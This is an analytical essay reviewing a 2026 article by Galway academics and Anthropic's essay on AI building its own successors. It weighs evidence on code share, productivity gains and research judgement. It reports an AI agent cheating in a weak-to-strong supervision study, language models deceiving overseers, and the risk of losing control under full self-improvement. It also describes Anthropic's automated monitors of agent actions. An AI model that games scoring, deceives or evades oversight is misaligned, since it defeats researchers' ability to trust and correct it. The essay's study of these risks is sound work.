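# Michael Madden and James McDermott on Anthropic's warning about recursive self-improvement (July 2026)

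## The article and the ideas it starts from

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could design a better AI system, which would then design an even better one, and so on. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) says the idea has a long history but stayed abstract and futuristic until recently, when AI systems became good enough at programming, mathematics, research and working coherently for long stretches to make it seem plausible.

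Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration in which AI systems do AI research and compress years of progress into months or less. AI could reach superintelligence slowly, without an explosion, and an explosion could end before producing superintelligence. Writers often link the two, however. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), for example, treats superintelligence as what an explosion would produce.

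In July 2026 Michael G. Madden and James McDermott of the University of Galway in Ireland wrote a short article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Madden is an Established Professor of Computer Science and heads the university's Machine Learning Research Group, and McDermott is a Senior Lecturer in Computer Science. They were responding to *When AI builds itself*, an essay in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warned that AI may soon build its own successors. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that essay, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic published it on 4 June.

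At least two other sites republished the Galway article. Stuff, a South African technology site, had published it by 10 July, with both authors' positions listed at the end. News Arena India had published it by 13 July as *Will recursive self-improvement spark AI superintelligence?* (2026), without the authors' names. In the original, McDermott says that he leads a project on debate between AI systems. The Indian editors wrote instead that "experts" are exploring the idea, so their readers cannot tell that one of the authors is recommending his own line of research. They also added a line under the headline saying that an Anthropic co-founder expects recursive self-improvement by 2028, a forecast that Madden and McDermott never mention.

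The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Large language models (AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and code, and produce text and code in turn) are very good at programming. Code is highly structured, simpler than human language and easy to test, and there is plenty of it to learn from.
2. People build language models out of code. So a language model can work on the code that produces language models, and can bring to the job most of what people have ever written down.
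3. A slow form of recursive self-improvement has therefore already begun.
4. Even the slow form is worrying, because language models have already deceived the people overseeing them.
5. A pause in development would be hard to arrange, because it works only if everyone pauses.
6. Governments should cooperate to curtail some AI research, perhaps with a right to inspect AI companies from the inside, and researchers should find ways for AI systems to check one another while a person watches.

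Madden and McDermott support the claim about programming with an observation from AtlanTec, a conference for Ireland's tech industry that their university hosts each year. Two years ago the companies there were mostly drawing up strategies for AI coding, last year they were experimenting with it, and now they are building it into their ordinary engineering work. This evidence is anecdotal, but hardly anyone disputes that language models can program. The step from programming to self-improvement needs more explanation than the article gives, and it helps to know first what a language model consists of.

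### How developers build a language model

Engineers first write a program that lays out the model as a long chain of arithmetic, mostly multiplications between big tables of numbers, and another program that trains it. The numbers in the tables, called weights, start out random, so the model initially produces gibberish.

The engineers then take an enormous collection of text and code and split it into tokens (words or pieces of words). During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have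 reduced the penalty, and adjusts all the weights slightly to match. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which for a large model takes thousands of chips and weeks or months. The model learns the rules of grammar and the facts of chemistry without anyone writing them in, because they help it predict text, and this knowledge ends up spread across the weights.

After the main run, developers adjust the weights further by training the model on examples of good answers, on people's judgements of its answers and, increasingly, on practice tasks with a score attached. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, by the pseudonymous blogger invertedpassion (2026), gives the example of a cross-border company buyout. A data firm hires an expert in such deals to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments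 and have the model attempt the tasks so that it gets better at them. AI agents, which are language models set up to act over many steps, such as running code, using tools and checking results, can now help build the environments, for instance by interviewing the expert.

So a language model could contribute at every stage. It could rewrite the training program to waste less computing power, test a new layout for the arithmetic, clean up or write some of the data, or set and mark practice tasks. None of this work changes the model's own weights, so the benefit goes to the next version, after another round of training.

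This explains why experts seemed to disagree in the same month. On 25 July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and the experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) replied that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Their reply fairly describes a single trained model, but it does not contradict Madden and McDermott, whose claim is about one model helping people to build another. Jack Clark made a similar distinction in October 2025. Béchard quotes him in Scientific American as saying that the field had not reached self-improving AI but had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

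Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase is. For language models, the most sensible answer is probably a line of models together with the company that trains them, since no single program improves itself in the way the phrase suggests.

### Good's argument

Madden and McDermott trace the idea back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Good made his case in 1965 in a paragraph that writers on AI have quoted ever since. Vinge quoted it in *Technological Singularity* (1993).

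Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He adds the premise that designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at designing machines than any person, and Good infers that it could design a machine better than itself. That inference is sound enough if people built the first ultraintelligent machine, because a designer that far surpasses its makers ought to be able to improve on what they made. The improved machine would be an even better designer, so the same reasoning applies to it. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that it would leave human intelligence far behind.

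"Unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the next improvement is 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. However long the series runs, no machine in it will be more than about 21% better than the first. If every generation improves by 10%, the machine after fifty generations is more than a hundred times better. Good gives no reason in his paragraph to expect the second pattern rather than the first. He also doesn't say how long a generation takes, and fifty generations in fifty days would be very different from fifty in fifty years. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg's 2010 complaint that the field still had hardly any models of how an intelligence explosion could happen.

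Good's version also starts from a more capable machine than the Galway article's does. His machine already beats every person at every kind of intellectual work, and the explosion follows. Madden and McDermott describe him as expecting an explosion once a machine "could design even better machines without human assistance". This is a weaker condition, since a machine might meet it while remaining worse than people at many other things. Madden and McDermott then treat superintelligence as a possible result of the process, while Good assumed something very like it at the start. Most people who discuss the subject now use the weaker condition, and it is more useful for thinking about the next few years. But Good's argument does not quite cover it, because a machine that is excellent at some parts of AI research and poor at others might get stuck on the parts it does badly.

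The article also shortens Good's most famous sentence. Madden and McDermott quote him as saying that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention man need ever make", but they leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* stops at the same point, and an essay on Gizmodo lists the condition as one of two things in Good's paper that people almost always leave out. The omission is still odd in an article about losing control of AI, because the condition would have helped Madden and McDermott's case by showing that Good did not take control for granted. He expected people to learn from the machine itself how to control it, which works only if the machine is already disposed to give them honest advice.

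According to the Gizmodo essay, people also leave out the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Madden and McDermott are therefore only half right that Good "warned" of an intelligence explosion. He saw the danger, and as early as 1959 he wrote that handing science over to machines might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. But in 1965 he wanted the machine built soon, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that counts against his prediction of the date more than against his argument, which only concerns what would happen once such a machine existed.

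### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the second thinker Madden and McDermott draw on, proposed a route to an ultraintelligent machine, which Good's paragraph does not provide. Yudkowsky is an American researcher who, in the 2000s, began building a community around the fear that recursive self-improvement could end in catastrophe, even human extinction. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defined a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, dates the wish for software that improves itself to the beginnings of computer science.

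To build a seed AI, programmers would write an AI with modest general intelligence and give it access to its own source code. If the AI improved one component, such as the routine that retrieves its memories, it would do everything that depends on memory a little better, including programming, and so it might notice a further improvement it had missed. Yudkowsky called this strong self-improvement, because the gains can make the AI better at improving itself. He contrasted it with human culture, where knowledge has accumulated at an accelerating pace while the brains producing it have stayed much the same. How far the process goes depends on whether each improvement reveals enough new ones to keep it going. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes, where one push might topple two of them or the whole row, depending on how they are arranged.

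Madden and McDermott describe the seed AI as "not very powerful" and as setting off a chain reaction of rapid developments. That is close to the short definition in LessWrong's *Seed AI*, where a program of minimal intelligence rewrites itself, without human help, until it reaches the human level or passes it. Yudkowsky's own account in 2002 was more cautious. He thought a seed AI would bring no benefit until it had some real intelligence to work with, and he called recursive self-improvement "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He expected human programmers to do almost all the improving at first. In his scheme the AI starts by making small mechanical optimisations, moves on to improving a handful of components, and then takes over a significant portion of the work while the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all the progress. Only later does it make the same kinds of improvement as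 the programmers, at first less well than they do. Somewhere beyond that lies a point where progress can continue without people, and Yudkowsky wrote that he had no idea where the point was or how fast things would move after it. (He changed his mind about a good deal in the paper. In a mailing-list reply, Yudkowsky (2006) said that many of his opinions had moved on since he wrote it.)

The stage at which the AI does much of the work and people supply the ideas sounds a lot like the AI companies of 2026, but the technology is quite different. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that could find the particular pieces of code behind its own thinking and rewrite them. A language model's code mostly specifies how to calculate with its weights, and nearly all of its ability lies in the weights themselves, of which a large model has hundreds of billions or more. A model would learn little about its own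 grasp of chemistry from reading its source code, just as a person would learn little about theirs from a textbook on neurons. Researchers can find and alter some of the patterns inside a model, but nobody knows how to make a model generally more capable by editing its weights one at a time.

Madden and McDermott write that language models can "inspect, edit and improve the code", which is true of the code that trains models. But a reader who has just read about the seed AI could easily take them to mean that a language model can improve itself in the same way. A seed AI could switch to its improved version at once, whereas a language model that finds a better training method has to wait until somebody pays for a training run, which produces a new model with new weights.

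AI agents are a partial exception. An agent consists of a model and the ordinary software around it, which includes the tools it can use, its standing instructions and the routine that checks its work. The agent can read and rewrite this software and run the new version the same afternoon. This is probably the closest thing to a seed AI in current practice, but it doesn't change the model's weights, which hold most of the ability.

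## Anthropic's view that AI may soon build its own successors

Favaro and Clark define "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly than Madden and McDermott do. In Anthropic's essay, the term covers only an AI system that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself. Favaro and Clark write that "we are not there yet" and that it may never happen, but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". They base their case on the fact that Anthropic's staff have been handing more and more of the work of building Claude to Claude itself. If this continued for long enough, and with enough compute (the computing power it takes to train AI, run it and test ideas about it), Claude would be doing all of that work.

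The work of building AI consists of engineering, such as writing code and keeping training runs going, and research, such as deciding what experiments to run and making sense of the results. New employees start with tasks that someone else has spelled out, like fixing a broken export button. With experience they are given a goal and choose the method, and the most senior staff decide what is worth working on. By this account, Claude can already carry out tasks that are spelled out and can often work out how to reach a goal, but it is much worse than people at choosing goals. Choosing them takes research judgement, which is the ability to decide which questions matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

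Some of the evidence comes from METR, an outside research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in terms of the time a skilled person would need, for a model to succeed at it half the time. Anthropic gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model released a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Favaro and Clark say this length now doubles about every four months, and that if the trend holds, in 2027 AI could be doing tasks that take a person weeks. But these tests can't show whether AI is speeding up the development of AI, so most of the essay is about Anthropic's own records.

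### Most of the code

In May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that staff merged into Anthropic's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code itself. The 80% covers lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it a conservative count, because the tracing has gaps and because other automatic tools, rather than people, produced some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have publicly quoted 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

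Writing code is only part of an engineer's work, however, so writing 80% of the code does not mean doing 80% of the work. Engineers also read, talk to each other, decide what to build and puzzle over failed experiments, and when they ask Claude for code they still have to explain what it should do and check the result. On the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one writer guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably get less than twice as much done, because AI makes it easy to produce "lots of very low value code". A reader objected that developers at good organisations are responsible for the quality of whatever they merge. That is true, but well-written code can still do something that hardly anyone needs.

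Computer scientists have a formula, Amdahl's law, for how much faster a whole job goes when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction p of the work goes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them go ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay as they were, so the job now takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 20 hours, so it can never go more than 5 times faster. Now suppose that coding is only half of the job and that AI speeds up 80% of the coding. Then 40 hours shrink to 4, the job takes 64 hours, and the gain is less than 1.6 times.

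| Share of the work that AI does ten times faster | Speed of the whole job | Limit if AI's part took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 100% | 10 times | none |

Raising the share of work done by AI from 80% to 95% roughly doubles the speed and quadruples the limit on speed. Once people do none of the work, compute is the only limit. A company could therefore hand over most of its work with fairly modest results, then see things change very quickly as it handed over the rest.

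Favaro and Clark discuss Amdahl's law themselves, and say Anthropic has already run into it because staff now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. Claude therefore also reviews every proposed change. When the company tested this reviewer on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past human engineers and caused incidents on claude.ai.

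### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024, when the rate barely changed. (Favaro and Clark also give the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and as 2024 in another.) Favaro and Clark describe the increase as the output of "the typical engineer", but the figure is an average, so a few very heavy users of Claude could account for much of the increase. They also concede that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

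Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the size of the overstatement. Kwa assumed, pessimistically, that AI helps researchers only with code, and used the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic model. In this model, a researcher's output is the amount of code multiplied by the amount of everything else, each raised to a power equal to its share of the researcher's time before AI. If coding used to take half the time, and the amount of code rises eightfold while everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

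This is more than Amdahl's law allows, since the limit would be 2 with half the job unchanged. Amdahl's law assumes that people go on doing the same job with the same amount of code in it. In Kwa's model, when code is quicker to write, people can use more of it in place of other effort, for instance by running a quick experiment instead of arguing about how it would turn out. Kwa points out that Anthropic's figure can't be explained if every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding could then only double the code each person produced, because the rest of the job would fill all their time. An eightfold rise means that people are getting Claude to write code they would not have bothered with before, or that Claude uses more lines to do the same thing. The value of the rise therefore depends mostly on how useful the extra code is.

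Some of the extra code probably isn't very useful. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The code may also be wordier. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.8 times as wordy as a person's, the eightfold rise is equivalent to about 4.4-fold, and the gain in research output drops to around 2. Kwa still thinks the true gain is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a central guess. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 8 times by the spring. Claude was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so wordiness can't explain much of that rise.

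Nate Rush of METR, who commented on a draft, disagreed. He thought that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is more like 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give a gain of only about 1.6. Only Anthropic could narrow this down, by sampling its own code and checking what people used it for.

The staff's own estimates are higher. In March 2026, 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams answered a poll about how much they were getting done with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, compared with having no AI at all. The median answer was around four times as much, on projects they would have been working on anyway. The poll was informal and optional, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower, and mention METR's finding that developers can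 overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The models have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) surveyed a wider range of engineers and researchers, who put the value of their work in March 2026 at twice what it would have been without AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

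Even a real fourfold gain would not make AI progress four times as fast, because researchers also need compute to try out their ideas at scale. In its April system card for Mythos Preview (a technical report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic estimated that the gain its staff reported made overall progress less than twice as fast. It added that doubling the speed of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. Kwa, using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thinks 3.5-fold would be enough. Part of this very large difference may come from measuring different things, but Anthropic hasn't published its calculation.

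The system card also describes early reports from inside Anthropic that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic investigated, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had given it. The June essay includes neither this finding nor the estimate for overall progress, though both would have helped readers.

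### Claude as a researcher

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test, which is to make a program that trains a small language model run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the result must pass the same correctness checks as the original. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives the average speedups: 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 for Opus 4.5 in November, 30 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 for Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic expects a skilled person to need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

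The size of these numbers depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, and Favaro and Clark warn against reading them as speedups of real training runs. They prefer to compare models with each other and with a person. The human comparison is incomplete, though, because Anthropic says how long a person would take to reach a fourfold speedup but not how much of a speedup they could achieve in a week. Speedups multiply, so three fourfold speedups in a row would give a 64-fold speedup, although each would presumably be harder to find than the last. The comparison between models is more convincing, and it shows that Claude has become extremely good at this kind of work in about a year, at least where someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result.

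In another experiment Claude had to come up with the ideas as well. The problem was whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, which stands in for the problem of people supervising AI that is cleverer than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small models, one about eight times the size of the other. The weak model labels a set of examples, making plenty of mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. The score is the share of the gap that the strong model closes:

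(result − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels. If the strong model gets 70% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and recovered 23% of the gap. Then nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days, each with its own workspace and access to a shared forum for findings. The agents recovered 97%, which took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000. The result is impressive, but the comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers were adjusting existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones and could submit their answers for scoring as often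 as they liked.

The agents' methods also transferred unevenly. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems. It also reports that when the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full training set-up, they got no significant improvement. The summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, so the failure may be weaker evidence about the agents' best work than it seems.

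Favaro and Clark acknowledge the poor transfer and note that people chose the problem and the scoring. They then write that setting the direction was the only meaningful part people played, but this was a large part. Anthropic picked the problem because it has a single objective score, which most problems in AI safety lack. People also gave each agent a different starting point. Without that, the agents all settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the human researchers had. People also had to catch the agents cheating. One agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it had the strong model pick that answer and ignore its teacher.

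The last test in the essay comes closest to measuring research judgement. Anthropic took real working sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, the testers found a moment where the researcher took a detour, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether each model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of the 129 cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

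Beating the researcher was easier than it sounds, because the testers had picked moments where the researcher's choice turned out badly. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark included this second set to check that the judge wasn't simply favouring Claude, and the result suggests it wasn't. The result also gives a rough sense of how much Claude still had to improve. If every research decision were like those in one of the two sets, Mythos Preview would have the better idea half the time only if about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were the kind that turned out badly. Most real decisions probably fall between the two, so the rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative than either number. With so few moments, though, chance alone could have moved each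 figure by eight or nine points.

### Choosing what to work on

Favaro and Clark consider the objection that choosing problems may matter most, in which case Claude is a capable assistant that could never drive AI progress by itself. They reply that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Big ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. Even if it never learns to choose problems well, each person at Anthropic could direct far more work than before. And it may well learn, just as AI systems that were once bad at explaining why a joke is funny became good at it. Favaro and Clark admit that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce research judgement.

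Anthropic gave another possible reply in its summary of the supervision study. If agents can run huge numbers of cheap experiments, they might find by brute force what a researcher with good judgement would have tried first. This seems right for small experiments that can be scored automatically. But no company can afford a full training run of a large model for each of thousands of ideas, so somebody has to choose the few worth testing, and good judgement is most valuable in making that choice.

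Favaro and Clark go too far when they write that even if Claude never acquires good judgement, the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", with people spending most of their time on the single-digit percentage of the work that consists of setting directions. If that share is 5%, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 20 times, however good Claude becomes at the other 95%. Doing twenty years of research in one would still be an astonishing change, but the acceleration would stop unless the human share kept shrinking or people got faster at their part. The human share can't reach zero until AI takes over the judgement too.

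### Three futures and a forecast

Anthropic's essay describes three possible futures. In one, the trend could stall because more data and compute can't produce research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Favaro and Clark think this is unlikely because every ability they can measure has kept improving along the same sort of curve. That is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as they partly acknowledge, growth can look exponential until shortly before it flattens.

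In the future Favaro and Clark consider most likely, AI does most of the development of AI while people still set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The remaining possibility is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors and the pace depends almost entirely on compute. Favaro and Clark are least sure what would happen to safety in that case. The models might solve problems that people haven't, or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might get worse with every generation until people lose control. They don't expect everything else to speed up to match, because drug trials would still need years to show a drug's long-term effects. They would like the world to have the option of a pause, and expect that Anthropic would join one if other leading developers verifiably did.

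Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, saw the same code figures as evidence of a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he expected progress to continue but said it might or might not speed up. Clark, by contrast, told a reporter on the day the essay came out that the big story was that AI progress would speed up in the coming years, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The code figures fit a one-off jump in productivity about as well as the start of a feedback loop, so they can't show whether progress will speed up.

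The essay gives no date for full recursive self-improvement, but Clark had estimated the timing a month earlier. On 4 May, in his newsletter Import AI, he put the chance that a leading AI model could train its own successor without people by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He gave 30% for 2027. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* the same week, he said it was more likely than not that by the end of 2028 one could tell an AI system "Make a better version of yourself" and it would go off and do it.

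Clark based the forecast mainly on public test results. He concluded that AI could already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that it was unclear how much of the research AI could do. One of his examples was PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents take small language models and train them further to improve their scores. By April the best agents were reaching 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions made by researchers at AI companies. Clark thought research needs some creativity, which as of May he had not seen from AI in a major way, so he didn't choose an earlier date.

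His two versions of the forecast are not quite equivalent. An AI system might train a successor using methods that people had already worked out, with more compute and fresher data, and this would arguably meet the wording in the newsletter. Making a better version of itself again and again would eventually require new methods, and developing those would take the research judgement that Anthropic's staff still supply. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, was also well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research and development, and was improving at about the expected rate.

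Clark also wrote that if his prediction hasn't come true by the end of 2028, there is probably some fundamental deficiency in the current technology, and people will have to invent something new. But the prediction could fail for more ordinary reasons. Chips or electricity could run short, as in the first of the essay's scenarios, or the companies could decide to keep people in charge of the work.

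## The Galway authors' view that a slow form has begun

Madden and McDermott quote Anthropic's "we are not there yet" and answer that "we are starting to see it happen". They argue that language models can work on the code they come from, and they cite Claude's share of Anthropic's code and the growing number of AI research papers as signs that recursive self-improvement is already happening. They call the process slow because people approve each round of improvement in some way and each round needs a long training period, so a cycle takes months or years.

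### Why language models are good at code

The most important reason they give for the models' skill at programming is probably that code is easy to test. A developer can give a model a programming problem and a set of tests, run hundreds of its attempts, and adjust its weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts. Salvaggio calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and credits it with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics. It also lets a model get better than the people whose code it learned from, because a program can pass the tests even if no person would have thought of it.

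Madden and McDermott also say that training data is abundant, but that may not last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. (Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's Jack Clark.) A shortage would be less of a problem for code than for most subjects, since models can produce their own attempts and learn from the ones that work.

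The claim that code is simpler than human language is true of grammar, but a large program can still be very hard to understand, for instance because it contains an old workaround that nobody explained. Even so, models have learned to work on large programs. According to Anthropic, they went from low single digits to nearly full marks in two years on SWE-bench, a test in which a model must fix a real bug reported in an open-source project and pass the project's own tests. Chan and colleagues warn that models with good benchmark results don't always make people more productive in real work. Madden and McDermott's three years of watching the AtlanTec conference help a little here, because the Irish IT companies there presumably wouldn't have built AI coding into their normal engineering if it only worked on tests. But few of those companies build language models, so the observation supports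 the premise about programming and has no bearing on whether AI is improving AI.

### From writing code to improving AI

The next step is weaker, because improvements to AI are often harder to test than code. Suppose Claude rewrites a training program to run faster. An engineer can run both versions for a few minutes and see whether the new one does the same calculations in less time. Now suppose Claude proposes a different mix of training data. The program will run without errors either way, and nobody will know whether the mix is better until they have trained a model on it. They can try it on a small model first, but Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, although researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases. So ease of testing, the main reason language models are good at programming, applies to only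 part of AI research. Salvaggio similarly argues that getting better at tasks a computer can mark doesn't show that a model is getting better at everything else it would need to improve itself.

Much of the work does seem to be of a kind that a computer can check, or at least where it is obvious whether the problem has been fixed. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system, and Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. In April 2026 Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Work like this helps Anthropic build the next model sooner, even though it doesn't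 involve discovering a better way to train one.

Madden and McDermott add that a language model can combine its programming with "almost all relevant human knowledge" from websites, books and academic publications. This is an overstatement, because AI companies keep much of what they know about building the strongest models to themselves. For example, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. A model trained only on public text would lack such knowledge. An AI agent working inside Anthropic may well have it, because the agent can read internal code and documents, so the improvement Madden and McDermott describe probably happens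 mostly inside a few companies.

### The evidence that it has started

Madden and McDermott introduce Claude's share of the code with the words "Despite Anthropic's statement", as if the company had contradicted itself. Their figures are close to the original. They change "more than 80%" to 80%, and "low single digits" before Claude Code's release to "less than 5%" at its release. But they also write that Claude produced the code "under direct human supervision", a phrase that isn't in Anthropic's essay. Favaro and Clark describe the engineer as "directing and reviewing". They also describe agents that hand hours of work to other agents, and a copy of Claude that reads every proposed change.

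The word "direct" matters because the article's case that the process is slow rests partly on people approving the work. Figures Anthropic released in September make the word look wrong. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, says that about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any moment, and that they made more than a billion decisions in August. An automatic monitor checked their actions beforehand and blocked about one in 50,000. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. People still set the goals and make the final decisions, but they aren't supervising most individual actions. The article's other phrase, that each cycle is "in some way gated by human approval", is much more accurate.

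The evidence from research papers is weaker. Madden and McDermott write that the number of AI papers has tripled over the past decade, which is about 12% growth a year. Language models were of little use to researchers for most of that decade, so AI can't have caused most of the growth. The money and people entering the field are a more likely explanation. They also say that most of these papers now use AI in some way, "whether in experimental design, coding, plotting graphs, or polishing prose", but they don't say how many use it for each purpose. AI that designs a better experiment might speed up a discovery, but polishing prose does nothing to improve the next model. It could even inflate the count by making it easier to publish papers that contain no more discoveries than before. And a published discovery only becomes part of a self-improvement loop if a developer uses it to build a better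 model.

Much better evidence appeared in September, when Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company rated its own research and engineering on a six-level scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At level 0 people work without AI, at level 3 they collaborate with it, and at level 5 the AI works without people. At level 4 a person gives a broad goal, Claude does most of the work from start to finish, and people supervise, check and make the final decisions. Anthropic gives the example of a data pipeline that breaks overnight. An engineer gives Claude the report and asks for a fix, and Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, runs the pipeline again and explains what it did.

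In August 2026, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic got these numbers by collecting about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorting them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then examined how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Using Claude to grade its own contribution is a weakness, and Anthropic concedes that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective. Still, grading errors alone would be unlikely to produce such a large rise in half a year, unless the grading had changed.

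These figures show that Claude does more of the work, but the work could still be going no faster. METR assessed the speed. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR combined scores from many benchmarks and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that speed by about 1.6.

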